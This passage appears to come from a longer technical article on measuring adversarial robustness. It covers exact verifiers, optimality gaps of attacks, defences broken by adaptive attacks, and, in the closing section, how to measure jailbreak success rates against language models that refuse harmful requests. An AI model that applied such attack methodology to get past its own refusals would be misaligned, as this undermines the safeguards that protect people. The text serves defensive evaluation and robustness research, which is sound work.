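If a is 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, which together with y ≥ z gives y = z. If a is 0, y can't exceed 0, so y = 0. The binary variable therefore indicates whether the ReLU is active. Another constraint requires a different label to score at least as high as the current one, and the solver minimises the distance r to the original input. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no coordinate may move by more than r.

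A ReLU needs a binary variable only if its argument can be both positive and negative in the search region. If the argument's lower bound l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, and if its upper bound u is at most 0, the ReLU is always inactive. Solvers therefore tighten these bounds before the search begins. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) point out in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that the difficulty grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs that remain undecided, not with the size of the network.

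The solver decides these ReLUs with a method called branch and bound:

1. It allows every binary variable to take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is an ordinary linear program, and its optimum is a lower bound on the distance. If all the binary variables happen to come out as 0 or 1, the solution is a real adversarial example.
2. If the lower bound is no smaller than the distance of the best adversarial example found so far, the solver discards this part of the problem.
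3. Otherwise, it picks an undecided ReLU, splits the problem into one part with a = 0 and one with a = 1, and treats each part in the same way.

When the solver has no parts of the search space left to check, the best adversarial example it has found is a nearest one. In the worst case, it must check all 2ᵏ on/off combinations of k undecided ReLUs. A good heuristic attack speeds up the search, because a close adversarial example lets the solver discard more parts early. If time runs out, the distance to the nearest adversarial example still lies between the solver's lower bound and the distance to the best example found.

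The score 1 − |z₁ + z₂| − |z₁ − z₂|, attacked from the origin, shows why splitting can be necessary. Its boundary distance is 0.5, so it is robust for a budget of 0.4. Within this budget, both z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂ range from −0.8 to 0.8. The relaxed problem allows each absolute value to be as large as 0.8 everywhere, even at the origin, so its lowest score is 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, which is too low to prove robustness. Fixing only the sign of z₁ + z₂ doesn't raise this bound, because at (0.4, 0.4) the first absolute value is 0.8 and the relaxation still allows 0.8 for the other. The score becomes linear only when both signs are fixed, and its minimum is then 0.2 in each of the four cases. For budgets of up to 0.25, the relaxation proves robustness without splitting. Larger budgets are harder because more ReLUs are undecided and the relaxation is looser.

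### What complete verifiers can handle

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. The main comparison of such tools is VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Thirteen tools from eleven teams took part in the latest round (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN won, as it had the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

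α,β-CROWN passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer instead of solving a linear program for every part of the problem. A graphics processor can do this for many parts at once. The tool combines these bounds with branch and bound, and it uses mixed-integer programming only for smaller networks. NeuralSAT, which came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026, borrows a technique from SAT solvers. When it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records the reason as a new clause to avoid similar combinations later.

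*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best verifiers can handle some networks with more than a million neurons when checking robustness to small perturbations, but that going beyond a few million remains difficult. This doesn't mean we can compute exact boundary distances for such networks, because a robustness instance in the competition is usually a yes-or-no question about one image and one budget. If the budget is small, most ReLUs may be decided from the start. The time limits of all the instances in a benchmark may total at most six hours, which allows 3.6 minutes each for 100 images. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets none if it runs out of time, so a winning tool may leave many instances unsettled.

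Even a finished proof usually assumes that the network computes with real numbers, whereas computers round after every operation. Manino and colleagues cite evidence that these rounding errors can invalidate many of the proofs. They also tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which account for rounding, on 912 small programs taken from neural network code. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%.

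Rounding also complicated the competition's rules. Earlier rounds accepted adversarial examples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove robustness, another could return an adversarial example, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, an example has to satisfy the input constraints exactly. Ladner and colleagues explain that if it violates the output constraints by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat the example as refuting another tool's proof.

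### Seven attacks compared with the exact distance

Early comparisons between attacks and exact solutions were small. In 2017, Carlini and colleagues tested how close the Carlini–Wagner attack came to the optimum on 90 MNIST samples, using a network with about 20,000 parameters. In 2019, Tjeng and colleagues published the solver MIPVerify and used it to find adversarial examples that PGD had missed.

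Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify for a much larger comparison. They trained nine networks on MNIST and nine on CIFAR10, a data set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each group of nine combined three architectures with three training methods: normal training, adversarial training, and adversarial training that also removes weights and ReLUs to make the network easier to verify. They then attacked 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR10 images under the ℓ∞ norm with seven methods and kept the nearest adversarial example that any of them found. After that, they ran the exact solver, with a limit of two hours for each main run. They published all the adversarial examples as a data set called UG100.

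The optimality gap is the percentage by which the distance found by an attack exceeds the exact distance. On average over the nine networks, the pool of seven attacks had a gap of 4.09% on MNIST and 2.21% on CIFAR10. The gap varied with the architecture and the training method:

| Network | Parameters | ReLUs before pruning | Images settled by the solver | Optimality gap of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
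| MNIST A | 79,510 | 100 | 82% to 99.6% | 1.5% to 2.5% |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 256 | 75% to 86% | 3.4% to 4.8% |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 288 | 86% to 97% | 4.5% to 8.8% |
| CIFAR10 A | 18,234 | 1,800 | 81% to 93% | 0.3% to 4.4% |
| CIFAR10 B | 11,330 | 980 | 56% to 82% | 1.4% to 3.2% |
| CIFAR10 C | 1,922 | 464 | 100% | 2.1% to 3.1% |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the network is to solve. MNIST A has by far the most parameters but only 100 ReLUs, and with adversarial training the solver solved almost every image. The worst gap, 8.8%, occurred on MNIST C with adversarial training. On that network, the attacks' distance was within 1/255 (one brightness step of an 8-bit image) of the exact distance for only 49% of the images, compared with an average of 80% on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR10. This test is stricter when the exact distance is larger, because an error of one step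 is small relative to 20 steps but large relative to two.

Individual attacks did much worse than the pool:

| Attack | Gap on MNIST | Gap on CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Basic iterative method (similar to PGD) | 10.9% | 20.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| DeepFool (repeated linear steps to the boundary) | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Brendel–Bethge (follows the boundary) | 18.5% | 509% |
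| Single gradient-sign step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

PGD and the closely related basic iterative method did best on MNIST, while DeepFool did best on CIFAR10. The Brendel–Bethge attack did poorly on average on MNIST, with a gap of 18.5%, but removing it from the pool would have raised the pool's gap from 4.1% to 6.8%, more than removing any other attack. Removing the single-gradient-step and random-noise attacks made no visible difference.

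More computation didn't always help. With a faster setting, the seven attacks took about eight hours on one desktop computer, and their combined gap was 4.65% on MNIST and 2.04% on CIFAR10. The CIFAR10 gap was slightly smaller than with the slower setting. One likely reason is that the slower version of the Brendel–Bethge attack took very small steps on CIFAR10. Its gap was 509% with 5,000 of these steps and 51% with 200 larger ones.

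The original comparison, including the exact runs and all tests, took about 45,000 core-hours. Marro and Lombardi don't say how much of this the exact solver used, but its share must have been large, because the unsettled runs alone would have taken about 11,500 core-hours if each used its full two hours on one core.

### How regular is the gap?

An attack that always overestimated the distance by exactly 10% would measure robustness as well as an exact one, because we could divide its result by 1.1. Marro and Lombardi therefore tested how well a linear function of the pool's distance predicts the exact distance. The average R², the share of the variation that the function accounts for, was 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR10. An R² of 0.992 still leaves a typical prediction error of about 9% of the standard deviation of the exact distances.

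They also fitted a cautious estimate, meant to exceed the true distance on only 1% of images, and tested it on images they had not used for fitting. With either attack setting, it was too high on 0.9% to 1.3% of these images for every network except one, where it was too high on 4.1%. The fit was less reliable in the other direction. For one MNIST network, an estimate meant to equal or exceed the true distance on 99% of images did so on only 90%.

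This correction is not a certificate, because the cautious estimate is meant to be wrong on 1% of images and nobody knows which ones. Fitting it also requires exact distances, which are hard to get for the networks where a correction would be most useful. A line fitted to one network may not work for another, since the right correction varies even among these small networks, whose average gaps on MNIST range from 1.5% to 8.8%.

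### Could the study favour the attacks?

The averages include only images for which the solver proved that it had found the nearest adversarial example. This leaves out 11.95% of the MNIST images and 16.30% of the CIFAR10 images on average, and 44% on one CIFAR10 network. The missing images probably have more undecided ReLUs than the others, and the attacks may do worse on them. If the average gap on these images were 20%, for example, the overall gap would be about 6% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR10.

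Leaving out unsettled images can't explain the small gap on CIFAR10 C, because the solver settled every image on all three versions of that network. The average gap there was 2.5%, compared with 2.0% on the other CIFAR10 networks. But CIFAR10 C has the fewest parameters of all the networks, so the images left out on the other networks could still have different gaps.

The choice of networks is a more serious limitation. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures that were reasonably accurate and that MIPVerify could solve. None of the networks they used has more than two layers of ReLUs. With normal training, these networks reached 90% to 96% accuracy on MNIST but only 48% to 56% on CIFAR10, far below what larger networks achieve. A network that is easy for the solver may also have a simpler loss surface, with fewer places where a gradient attack can get stuck.

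The attacks also had some advantages. Marro and Lombardi spent about three months tuning the attacks' settings by hand instead of using the defaults that developers usually recommend. They tuned on 250 images per data set and excluded those images from the results, so they tuned the attacks for these networks but not on the test images. They also left out defences that mask gradients.

The result may not hold for a single attack on a larger network. In the experiment by Awasthi and colleagues, PGD missed many adversarial examples that their semidefinite attack found.

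### From a gap in distance to missed adversarial examples

The gap measures how far an attack overshoots, but most evaluations count how many inputs it breaks within a fixed budget ε. If an attack overestimates every distance by a fraction g, it succeeds only when (1 + g) times the true distance is at most ε. It therefore misses exactly the inputs whose boundary distance lies between ε/(1 + g) and ε. The number of such inputs depends on how the distances are distributed.

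Suppose the boundary distances are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, the budget is 0.05, and the attack overestimates every distance by 4%. Half of all inputs are then attackable. The attack finds an adversarial example only if the boundary distance is at most 0.05/1.04 ≈ 0.0481, which holds for 48.1% of inputs. It misses the remaining 1.9% of all inputs, or 3.8% of the attackable ones, so its attack recall is 96.2%. Under the same assumptions, an attack with a gap of 19.4%, like PGD's on CIFAR10, would miss about 16% of the attackable inputs.

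If the distances cluster around the budget, the same 4% overestimate causes many more misses. With distances spread evenly between 0.045 and 0.055, half of the inputs are still attackable at a budget of 0.05, and the attack misses 38% of those, or 19% of all inputs. If no distance lies between 0.0481 and 0.05, the overestimate causes no misses.

The average gap also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. An attack could be exact on 99% of inputs and return five times the true distance on the other 1%, chosen at random. Its average distance would again be 4% too large. If the true distances were spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, it would miss only 0.8% of the attackable inputs at a budget of 0.05. But the distances it returned for those missed inputs would range from 0.05 to 0.25, so a slightly larger budget would reveal only a few of them. If the attack instead overestimated every distance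 by 4%, increasing the budget from 0.05 to 0.052 would reveal every input that was attackable at 0.05.

We therefore can't calculate the attack recall at a given budget from the published averages. UG100 contains both distances for each image, so anyone can compute the recall on these networks, at least for the images the solver settled.

### The best of many attacks as a substitute for the optimum

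For networks too large to solve exactly, the AttackBench benchmark compares each attack with the attack frontier, the best result from a pool of attacks. Scionis and colleagues used this method to choose their ensembles. They worked with 30 defended models, 20 trained on CIFAR10 and 10 on ImageNet.

The comparison uses a curve that shows what share of images a model still classifies correctly as the budget grows. A stronger attack lowers the curve, so the area A under it is smaller. The attack's score is

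(C · ε₀ − A) / (C · ε₀ − A\*)

where A\* is the area under the frontier's curve, C is the model's accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier leaves no image correctly classified. An attack that matches the frontier on the whole curve scores 100%.

On the 13 models that Scionis and colleagues kept for testing, the average scores were:

| Norm | AutoAttack | Ensemble with 4,000 queries | Ensemble with 12,000 queries |
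|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.9% |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

These scores make the attacks look closer to the frontier than they are, because the denominator includes all the area above the frontier's curve. The area under a curve is the average distance found, counting misclassified images as zero and capping distances at ε₀. Suppose a model classifies every image correctly, ε₀ is 1, and the average distance on the frontier is 0.3. An attack that scores 97.1% then finds an average distance of about 0.320, which is 6.8% above the frontier's. A score of 99.6% corresponds to a gap of 0.9%.

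The comparison also favours the ensembles, because their attacks come from the pool that defines the frontier and AutoAttack is not in that pool. AutoAttack also works at fixed budgets, so Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct its curve from ten budgets per model.

A direct comparison at the budgets researchers normally use avoids both problems. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles broke at least as many images as AutoAttack in 28 of 39 combinations of model and norm. On average, they broke 1.5 percentage points more images under the ℓ2 norm and 0.2 points fewer under the ℓ∞ norm. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model attacked under the ℓ2 norm, where 20.3% of 1,000 images withstood AutoAttack but only 15.5% withstood the ensemble. At least 48 of the 203 images that had appeared robust were therefore attackable.

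The frontier can show that an attack is weak, but not that it is close to the optimum, because every attack in the pool may miss the same adversarial examples. All the attacks in this pool use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the pool doesn't faithfully evaluate defences that hide their gradients. If UG100's seven attacks were the pool, the best of them would define the frontier and score 100%, even on the MNIST network where its distances were 8.8% too large.

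### The band between attacks and certificates

Certificates limit how many vulnerable inputs an attack could have missed. If an attack succeeds on a share E of the inputs and a verifier certifies a share R as robust, the true share of robust inputs lies between R and 1 − E. The status of the remaining inputs is unknown, because the attack found no adversarial example for them and the verifier found no proof of robustness.

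*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) gives an MNIST example in which verifiers certify 36% of the inputs as robust and the upper limit on the robust share is 48%. The attack has therefore succeeded on 52% of the inputs, and at most 64% are attackable, so its attack recall is between about 81% (52/64) and 100%. Comparing the attack with other attacks cannot provide such a lower limit.

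Better certificates narrow this band without any change to the attack. In the same example, a verifier based on semidefinite programming certified only 22% of the inputs on its own, partly because it often failed to converge. Running a faster verifier based on linear programming first, and the semidefinite one only on the remaining inputs, raised the share to 36% and cut the running time from 156 to 72 minutes. If the share had stayed at 22%, we would have known only that the attack's recall was at least 52/78, or 67%.

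A complete verifier can close the band for every input it resolves within the time limit. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen speed this up for a whole test set by verifying similar inputs together, which cut the average analysis time on their MNIST and CIFAR10 networks from 13 hours to 5. Networks that complete verifiers can't handle leave only faster methods with looser bounds, which usually fail more often as the network gets deeper or the perturbation budget grows.

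## How should an attack's success rate be read?

An attack's success rate depends both on how fragile the model is and on how good the attack is at finding adversarial examples for it:

success rate = attackable share × attack recall

Suppose 800 of 1,000 tested inputs are attackable and the attack succeeds on 400 of them. Its recall is 0.5, and its success rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. An attack with perfect recall would have the same success rate on a model with only 400 attackable inputs. Since recall can't exceed 1, the success rate is a lower bound on the attackable share of the tested inputs. *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (Bastani, Ioannou and colleagues, 2016) calls this share the adversarial frequency and notes that overestimating boundary distances leads to underestimating the frequency.

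Many evaluations instead report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Every adversarial example the attack misses raises this figure, so it is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

Converting between an attack's success rate and a model's robust accuracy requires the model's accuracy without an attack. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 450 of those 900. The robust accuracy is 45%, since the model still classifies 450 of the 1,000 images correctly. The attack's success rate is 50% if we count only the 900 images the model first classified correctly, but 45% if we count all 1,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, the invented examples below assume the model classifies every input correctly without an attack.

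### Undecided inputs and sampling error

Suppose an attack breaks 620 of 1,000 inputs, a verifier certifies another 250 as robust, and 130 remain undecided. Between 62% and 75% of the inputs are attackable, so the attack's recall is between about 83% (620/750) and 100%.

If the 1,000 inputs are a random sample from a larger population, the 62% also has sampling error, with a 95% margin of 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/1,000), or about 3 percentage points. Testing 10,000 inputs would shrink the margin to about 1 point but still leave roughly 13% of the inputs undecided. A better attack or verifier would reduce the undecided share but not the sampling error. The attackable share of the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 78%. Reporting only "62% ± 3" omits the uncertainty from undecided inputs, which is larger than the sampling error.

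### Why the weaker model can look safer

Suppose researchers run the same attack on two models:

| Model | Attackable share | Attack recall | Success rate | Reported robust accuracy | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.9 | 54% | 46% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 0.5 | 40% | 60% | 20% |

Model B looks safer, although it has half as many robust inputs as A. The success rates would rank the models correctly only if the attack's recall on B were above 54/80, or 67.5%. Using the same attack on both models doesn't ensure equal recall, because recall also depends on the model. For example, gradient masking lowers recall.

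Certificates for A can't correct the ranking on their own, since a verifier can certify at most the 40% of A's inputs that are robust, while B still appears to be 60% robust. We also need a better attack on B. If a new attack breaks 70% of B's inputs and a verifier certifies 35% of A's, then B is at most 30% robust and A is at least 35% robust, so A is more robust on these inputs.

Scionis and colleagues suggest a shortcut for comparing a new defence with an established one. They attack the new model with 4,000 queries per input and compare its robust accuracy with that of the established model after 12,000 queries. If the new model is already worse at every perturbation budget, they reject it, because further queries can only lower its measured robust accuracy. This shows which model will look better after 12,000 queries with these attacks, but not which is more robust, because the established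 model's measured accuracy is also only an upper bound on its true robust accuracy. At the single budget in the table, this rule would reject A in favour of B.

Bastani and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in 2016. They fine-tuned a small MNIST network on adversarial examples from an older attack, and separately on examples from their own attack. Theirs solves a linear program on the region around the input where the network is linear. They then ran both attacks on the test images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 20 brightness steps out of 255. Because the stronger attack's success rate is a lower bound on the attackable share, it also limits the recall of the older one:

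| Network | Older attack succeeded on | Linear-programming attack succeeded on | Recall of the older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32% | 7.15% | at most 18% |
| Fine-tuned on the older attack's examples | 0.99% | 6.97% | at most 14% |
| Fine-tuned on the linear-programming attack's examples | 1.12% | 5.03% | at most 22% |

When tested with the older attack, the network fine-tuned on that attack's own examples looks the most robust of the three, but its lead over the other fine-tuned network is only 13 of 10,000 test images, which could be chance. The stronger linear-programming attack succeeds on 194 more images against it than against the other fine-tuned network. Fine-tuning on the older attack's examples reduced that attack's success rate by a quarter but the linear-programming attack's by less than 3%, so the network had mostly learned to resist the older attack.

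Bastani and colleagues judged one network with the same attack that had supplied its training examples, which weakens their comparison. A third attack would have been a fairer test. They also tried the single gradient-sign step, which found an adversarial example for only one of the 10,000 test images, although at least 715 could be attacked on the original network.

### Defences whose reported robustness fell

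*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Better attacks circumvented six of these seven completely and one partly, while staying within the original budgets. The claims of the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

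One possible remedy was to test each defence with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed for that defence. Almost no developers did this in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. It was not enough. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, circumvented all thirteen of the defences they studied, although most of the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks. Here are some of the results from both papers, all for an ℓ∞ budget of about 0.031:

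| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under a better attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. With 80% accuracy under attack, it seemed far better than ordinary adversarial training, for which Athalye and colleagues measured 47% at the same budget. Under their attack it fell to 30%, so adding the encoding to adversarial training had apparently made the model less robust. The original attack's recall was at most 20/70, or 29%. (Strictly speaking, 30% and 47% are still both upper bounds.)

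k-Winners-Take-All keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, which makes the network's output jump after tiny changes to the input. The original evaluation used only 20 to 40 gradient steps and no repetitions. Tramèr and colleagues report that repetitions alone can often reduce accuracy by 10% or more. Even with 400 steps, a standard attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. Averaging the gradient over many random perturbations brought the accuracy down to 0.16%.

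Another of the thirteen defences tries to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Its reported detection rate of 71.4% fell to 0% under an attack designed for the detector. The original evaluation had measured how well the detector recognised examples from standard attacks, which tend to be either unusually close to the decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence. An attack on a model with a detector succeeds only if it changes the label and escapes detection, so the success rate has to count only examples that do both.

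Tramèr and colleagues' attacks succeeded against all thirteen defences they studied. This doesn't mean that every published defence fails, because they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, not a random sample. But they reported every defence they had initially selected, and the developers of all but one acknowledged that the attack worked.

Recent corrections on standard benchmarks are smaller. In the 2026 comparison by Scionis and colleagues, robust accuracy was at most 4.8 percentage points lower under their ensemble than under AutoAttack. Some rankings also changed. Under the ℓ2 norm, two CIFAR10 models had robust accuracies of 70.9% and 70.3% against AutoAttack, but 70.1% and 70.4% against the ensemble. Each model was tested on only 1,000 images, so the two models differ by a few images under either attack, which is not a good reason to prefer one of them.

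One likely reason for the smaller corrections is that these models mostly use adversarial training, which doesn't deliberately hide gradients. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training has stayed robust in tests, but it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs, and its robustness doesn't carry over to other kinds of perturbation.

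### Signs that an attack failed for its own reasons

The attackable share doesn't depend on the attack, and it can't fall when the budget grows. Results that seem to contradict this reveal missed adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many small steps.
- An attack without access to the model's internals succeeds more often than one with full access.
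- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.
- The success rate stays below 100% even when the budget is unlimited.

We can often use such a sign to calculate an upper limit on recall. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of inputs with a budget of 0.03 but only 35% with a budget of 0.06. At least 40% of inputs are attackable at the larger budget, so the attack's recall there is at most 35/40, or 87.5%.

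The original evaluation of thermometer encoding contained a similar warning. The attack with full access left an accuracy of 80%, but adversarial examples made for a different model reduced it to 67%, which already showed that 80% was too high an estimate of accuracy under attack. At least 33% of the images were misclassified under some attack, so the attack with full access had accounted for at most 20/33, or 61%, of these.

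Another simple check is to run the attack with a very large budget. If pixels range from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attack turn every image into the same uniform grey. The model gives this grey image a single label, so it can't be robust on images from more than one class. On a test set with ten equally large classes, the true robust accuracy is therefore at most 10%. If the model's accuracy under the attack is 40%, the attack has missed adversarial examples for at least 30% of the images.

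Tramèr and colleagues noticed other signs that the attacks in the k-Winners-Take-All evaluation were weak. Some attacks minimised the ℓ2 norm, although the evaluation measured success under the ℓ∞ norm. These attacks should have done much worse than those designed for the ℓ∞ norm, but their results were often within a few percentage points, which suggested that the ℓ∞ attacks were also performing badly. The evaluation also relied on transferring adversarial examples from a separately trained model. Tramèr and colleagues consider this method weak and estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half of the time.

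An attack can pass all these checks and still have low recall. The first evaluation of the detector that fell from 71.4% to 0% showed no clear warning signs. Tramèr and colleagues thought the paper's reporting of little beyond detection rates might itself be a warning sign.

### What a report should state

An attack's success rate has no clear meaning without the norm and the budget. In the comparison by Scionis and colleagues, one CIFAR10 model under attack classified 66.7% of images correctly with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, but only 7.8% with an ℓ1 budget of 12. The ranking of defences also depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR10 defences moved by at least five places. They therefore recommend reporting robust accuracy over a range of budgets.

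A success rate measured at one budget can also miss an improvement. When Bastani and colleagues fine-tuned a larger network on CIFAR10, the share of images on which their attack succeeded within 20 brightness steps fell only from 61.5% to 59.6%. But the average perturbation in the successful attacks grew from 2.82 to 3.88 steps, so the network had become somewhat more robust to very small changes.

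The report should also state the number of steps and restarts, and how the results of several attacks are combined. Athalye and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it. Suppose one attack breaks 50 of 100 images, another breaks 45, and 30 images are in both groups. Together they break 65, which is 15 more than the better attack alone.

Plotting the success rate against computation shows whether the attack was still improving when it stopped. On one ImageNet model under the ℓ1 norm, the ensemble by Scionis and colleagues left a robust accuracy of 35.2% after 4,000 queries per image, 32.9% after 8,000 and 32.0% after 12,000. AutoAttack's 34.5% lies between the first two figures, so which method looks stronger depends on when the ensemble stops. A flat curve is more reassuring, but the attack may be stuck. In the earlier example with ten separate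 coordinates, a gradient attack could run for hundreds of thousands of restarts without succeeding.

Slowing down an attack doesn't make a defence more robust. Athalye and colleagues give the example of two defences that are equally robust even though finding an adversarial example takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other. They object to limiting the attacker to, say, fewer than several thousand steps. An evaluation should report the computation used as evidence about the attack's recall, not as a limit that real attackers will respect.

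For a new defence, readers also need to know how the researchers adapted the attack to it. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without changing it. They argue that adaptation can't be automated, and they describe their failed attempts as well as their final attack so that others can learn from both. If the developers change the defence after seeing the results, they need a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the attack on the finished defence to evaluating a model on test data.

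Models that use randomness need a rule for counting successful attacks. One of the thirteen defences misclassified 5% to 10% of unaltered images because it drew only a few random samples for each prediction. If the chance of an error is 7%, submitting the same image 50 times has a 97% chance of producing at least one error. Counting any single error as a success would therefore make almost every image look attackable without any perturbation. For one randomised defence, Athalye and colleagues also applied a stricter rule, which counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten, and accuracy was still below 10%.

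A report should state how much access to the model the attacker had, and include certificates wherever a verifier can provide them. Publishing the code and the trained model lets others run better attacks later and lower the upper bound on robust accuracy without repeating the study.

### Attacks as a safety check

Some safety checks treat a failed attack as a pass. Suppose a company releases a model whenever an attack succeeds on fewer than 5% of its inputs. If 50% of a model's inputs are attackable and the attack's recall is 8%, the success rate is 4% and the model passes. Low recall makes any such threshold easier to meet, so these checks also need evidence about recall.

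Counter-Attack, the defence by Marro and Lombardi described earlier, applies the same idea to single inputs. When it uses a heuristic attack, it can err only by passing an input on which the model isn't robust. It can instead compute lower bounds on the boundary distance and pass only the inputs these certify, which rules out that error but may cause it to flag inputs on which the model is robust.

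Marro and Lombardi note that the two methods can be combined. Suppose a model receives 10,000 inputs and is robust on 9,500 of them. The attack has a recall of 96%, and the verifier can certify 8,000 of the robust inputs:

| Check | Passed | Flagged | Passed although not robust | Flagged although robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 9,520 | 480 | 20 | 0 |
| Verifier only | 8,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,500 |

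Together, they prove that 8,000 inputs are robust and 480 are not. This leaves 1,520 for a slower check, for example by an exact solver or a person.

A wider threshold can also compensate for an attack's errors. If an attack never overestimates the boundary distance by more than 10%, flagging every input with an estimated distance of up to 1.1ε catches all the non-robust ones. It also flags some robust inputs with distances between ε and 1.1ε. For practical attacks, however, such a limit on the error has usually been observed on test images rather than proved.

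Recall measured on test images may also be too optimistic for a system under attack. Attackers who know which heuristic the check uses can look for inputs it misses, so an attack with 96% recall on ordinary images might miss almost all the inputs they choose. An exact attack misses none of them, so its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the check.

The norm matters here as well. An exact check with an ℓ∞ radius of ε also stops every ℓ2 attack of up to ε, because the ℓ∞ norm of a change is never larger than its ℓ2 norm. In the other direction, the protection is much weaker. For images with 784 pixels, an exact ℓ2 check with a radius of 2.8 guarantees protection only against ℓ∞ attacks of up to 2.8/√784 = 0.1. (The paper's theorem says that attacks with a radius "greater than or equal to" ε fail, but the argument needs "at most".)

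### Success rates for language models

An attack on a language model usually tries to get a harmful answer to a request that the model should refuse. The input consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. A token can't change slightly the way a pixel can, and there is no generally accepted norm for the distance between two prompts. The closest equivalent of a budget is a rule about which prompts the attacker may use. A request is then attackable if at least one permitted prompt leads to a harmful answer.

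If the attacker may write anything, nearly every request might be attackable. In that case the success rate is close to the attack's recall, and it mostly measures how well the attack searches for prompts. How the success rate grows with the number of attempts or the amount of computation may be more informative.

Checking a success now requires judging whether an answer is harmful, not just comparing labels. In large evaluations, the judge is often another language model. Suppose 10% of answers are harmful, and the judge recognises 90% of these but also marks 5% of the harmless answers as harmful. The reported success rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 13.5%. This exceeds the true rate for these attempts, so we can no longer rely on it as a lower bound.

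If people label a sample of the answers, we can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), which is 10%. The correction is sensitive to errors in the estimates. If we wrongly assumed a false alarm rate of 8%, we would get 6.7%. Alternatively, people can check every answer that the judge marks as harmful. The judge marks 135 of 1,000 answers, and 90 of these are harmful. The confirmed rate of 9% is again a lower bound, as long as the people checking make no mistakes.

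Language models usually generate their answers partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Many evaluations therefore allow k attempts per request and count a success if any of them works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the best-of-k success rate is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 2% and k = 100, it is 87%.

We can't calculate this rate from the average success rate of single attempts, because requests differ. The following example shows how the comparison between two models can depend on k:

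| Model | Chance of success per attempt | Success rate with 1 attempt | Success rate with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2% for every request | 2% | 87% |
| D | 50% for a tenth of requests, 0% for the rest | 5% | 10% |

Model C looks safer than Model D when an attack gets one attempt and far less safe when it gets 100. Comparing C's single-attempt rate with D's best-of-100 rate would not show which model is safer.

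False alarms also add up over many attempts. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly marks 1% of its answers as harmful. If the errors are independent, the measured best-of-100 success rate is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A judge that is accurate enough for single attempts may therefore be useless for best-of-100 results unless someone checks the successes.

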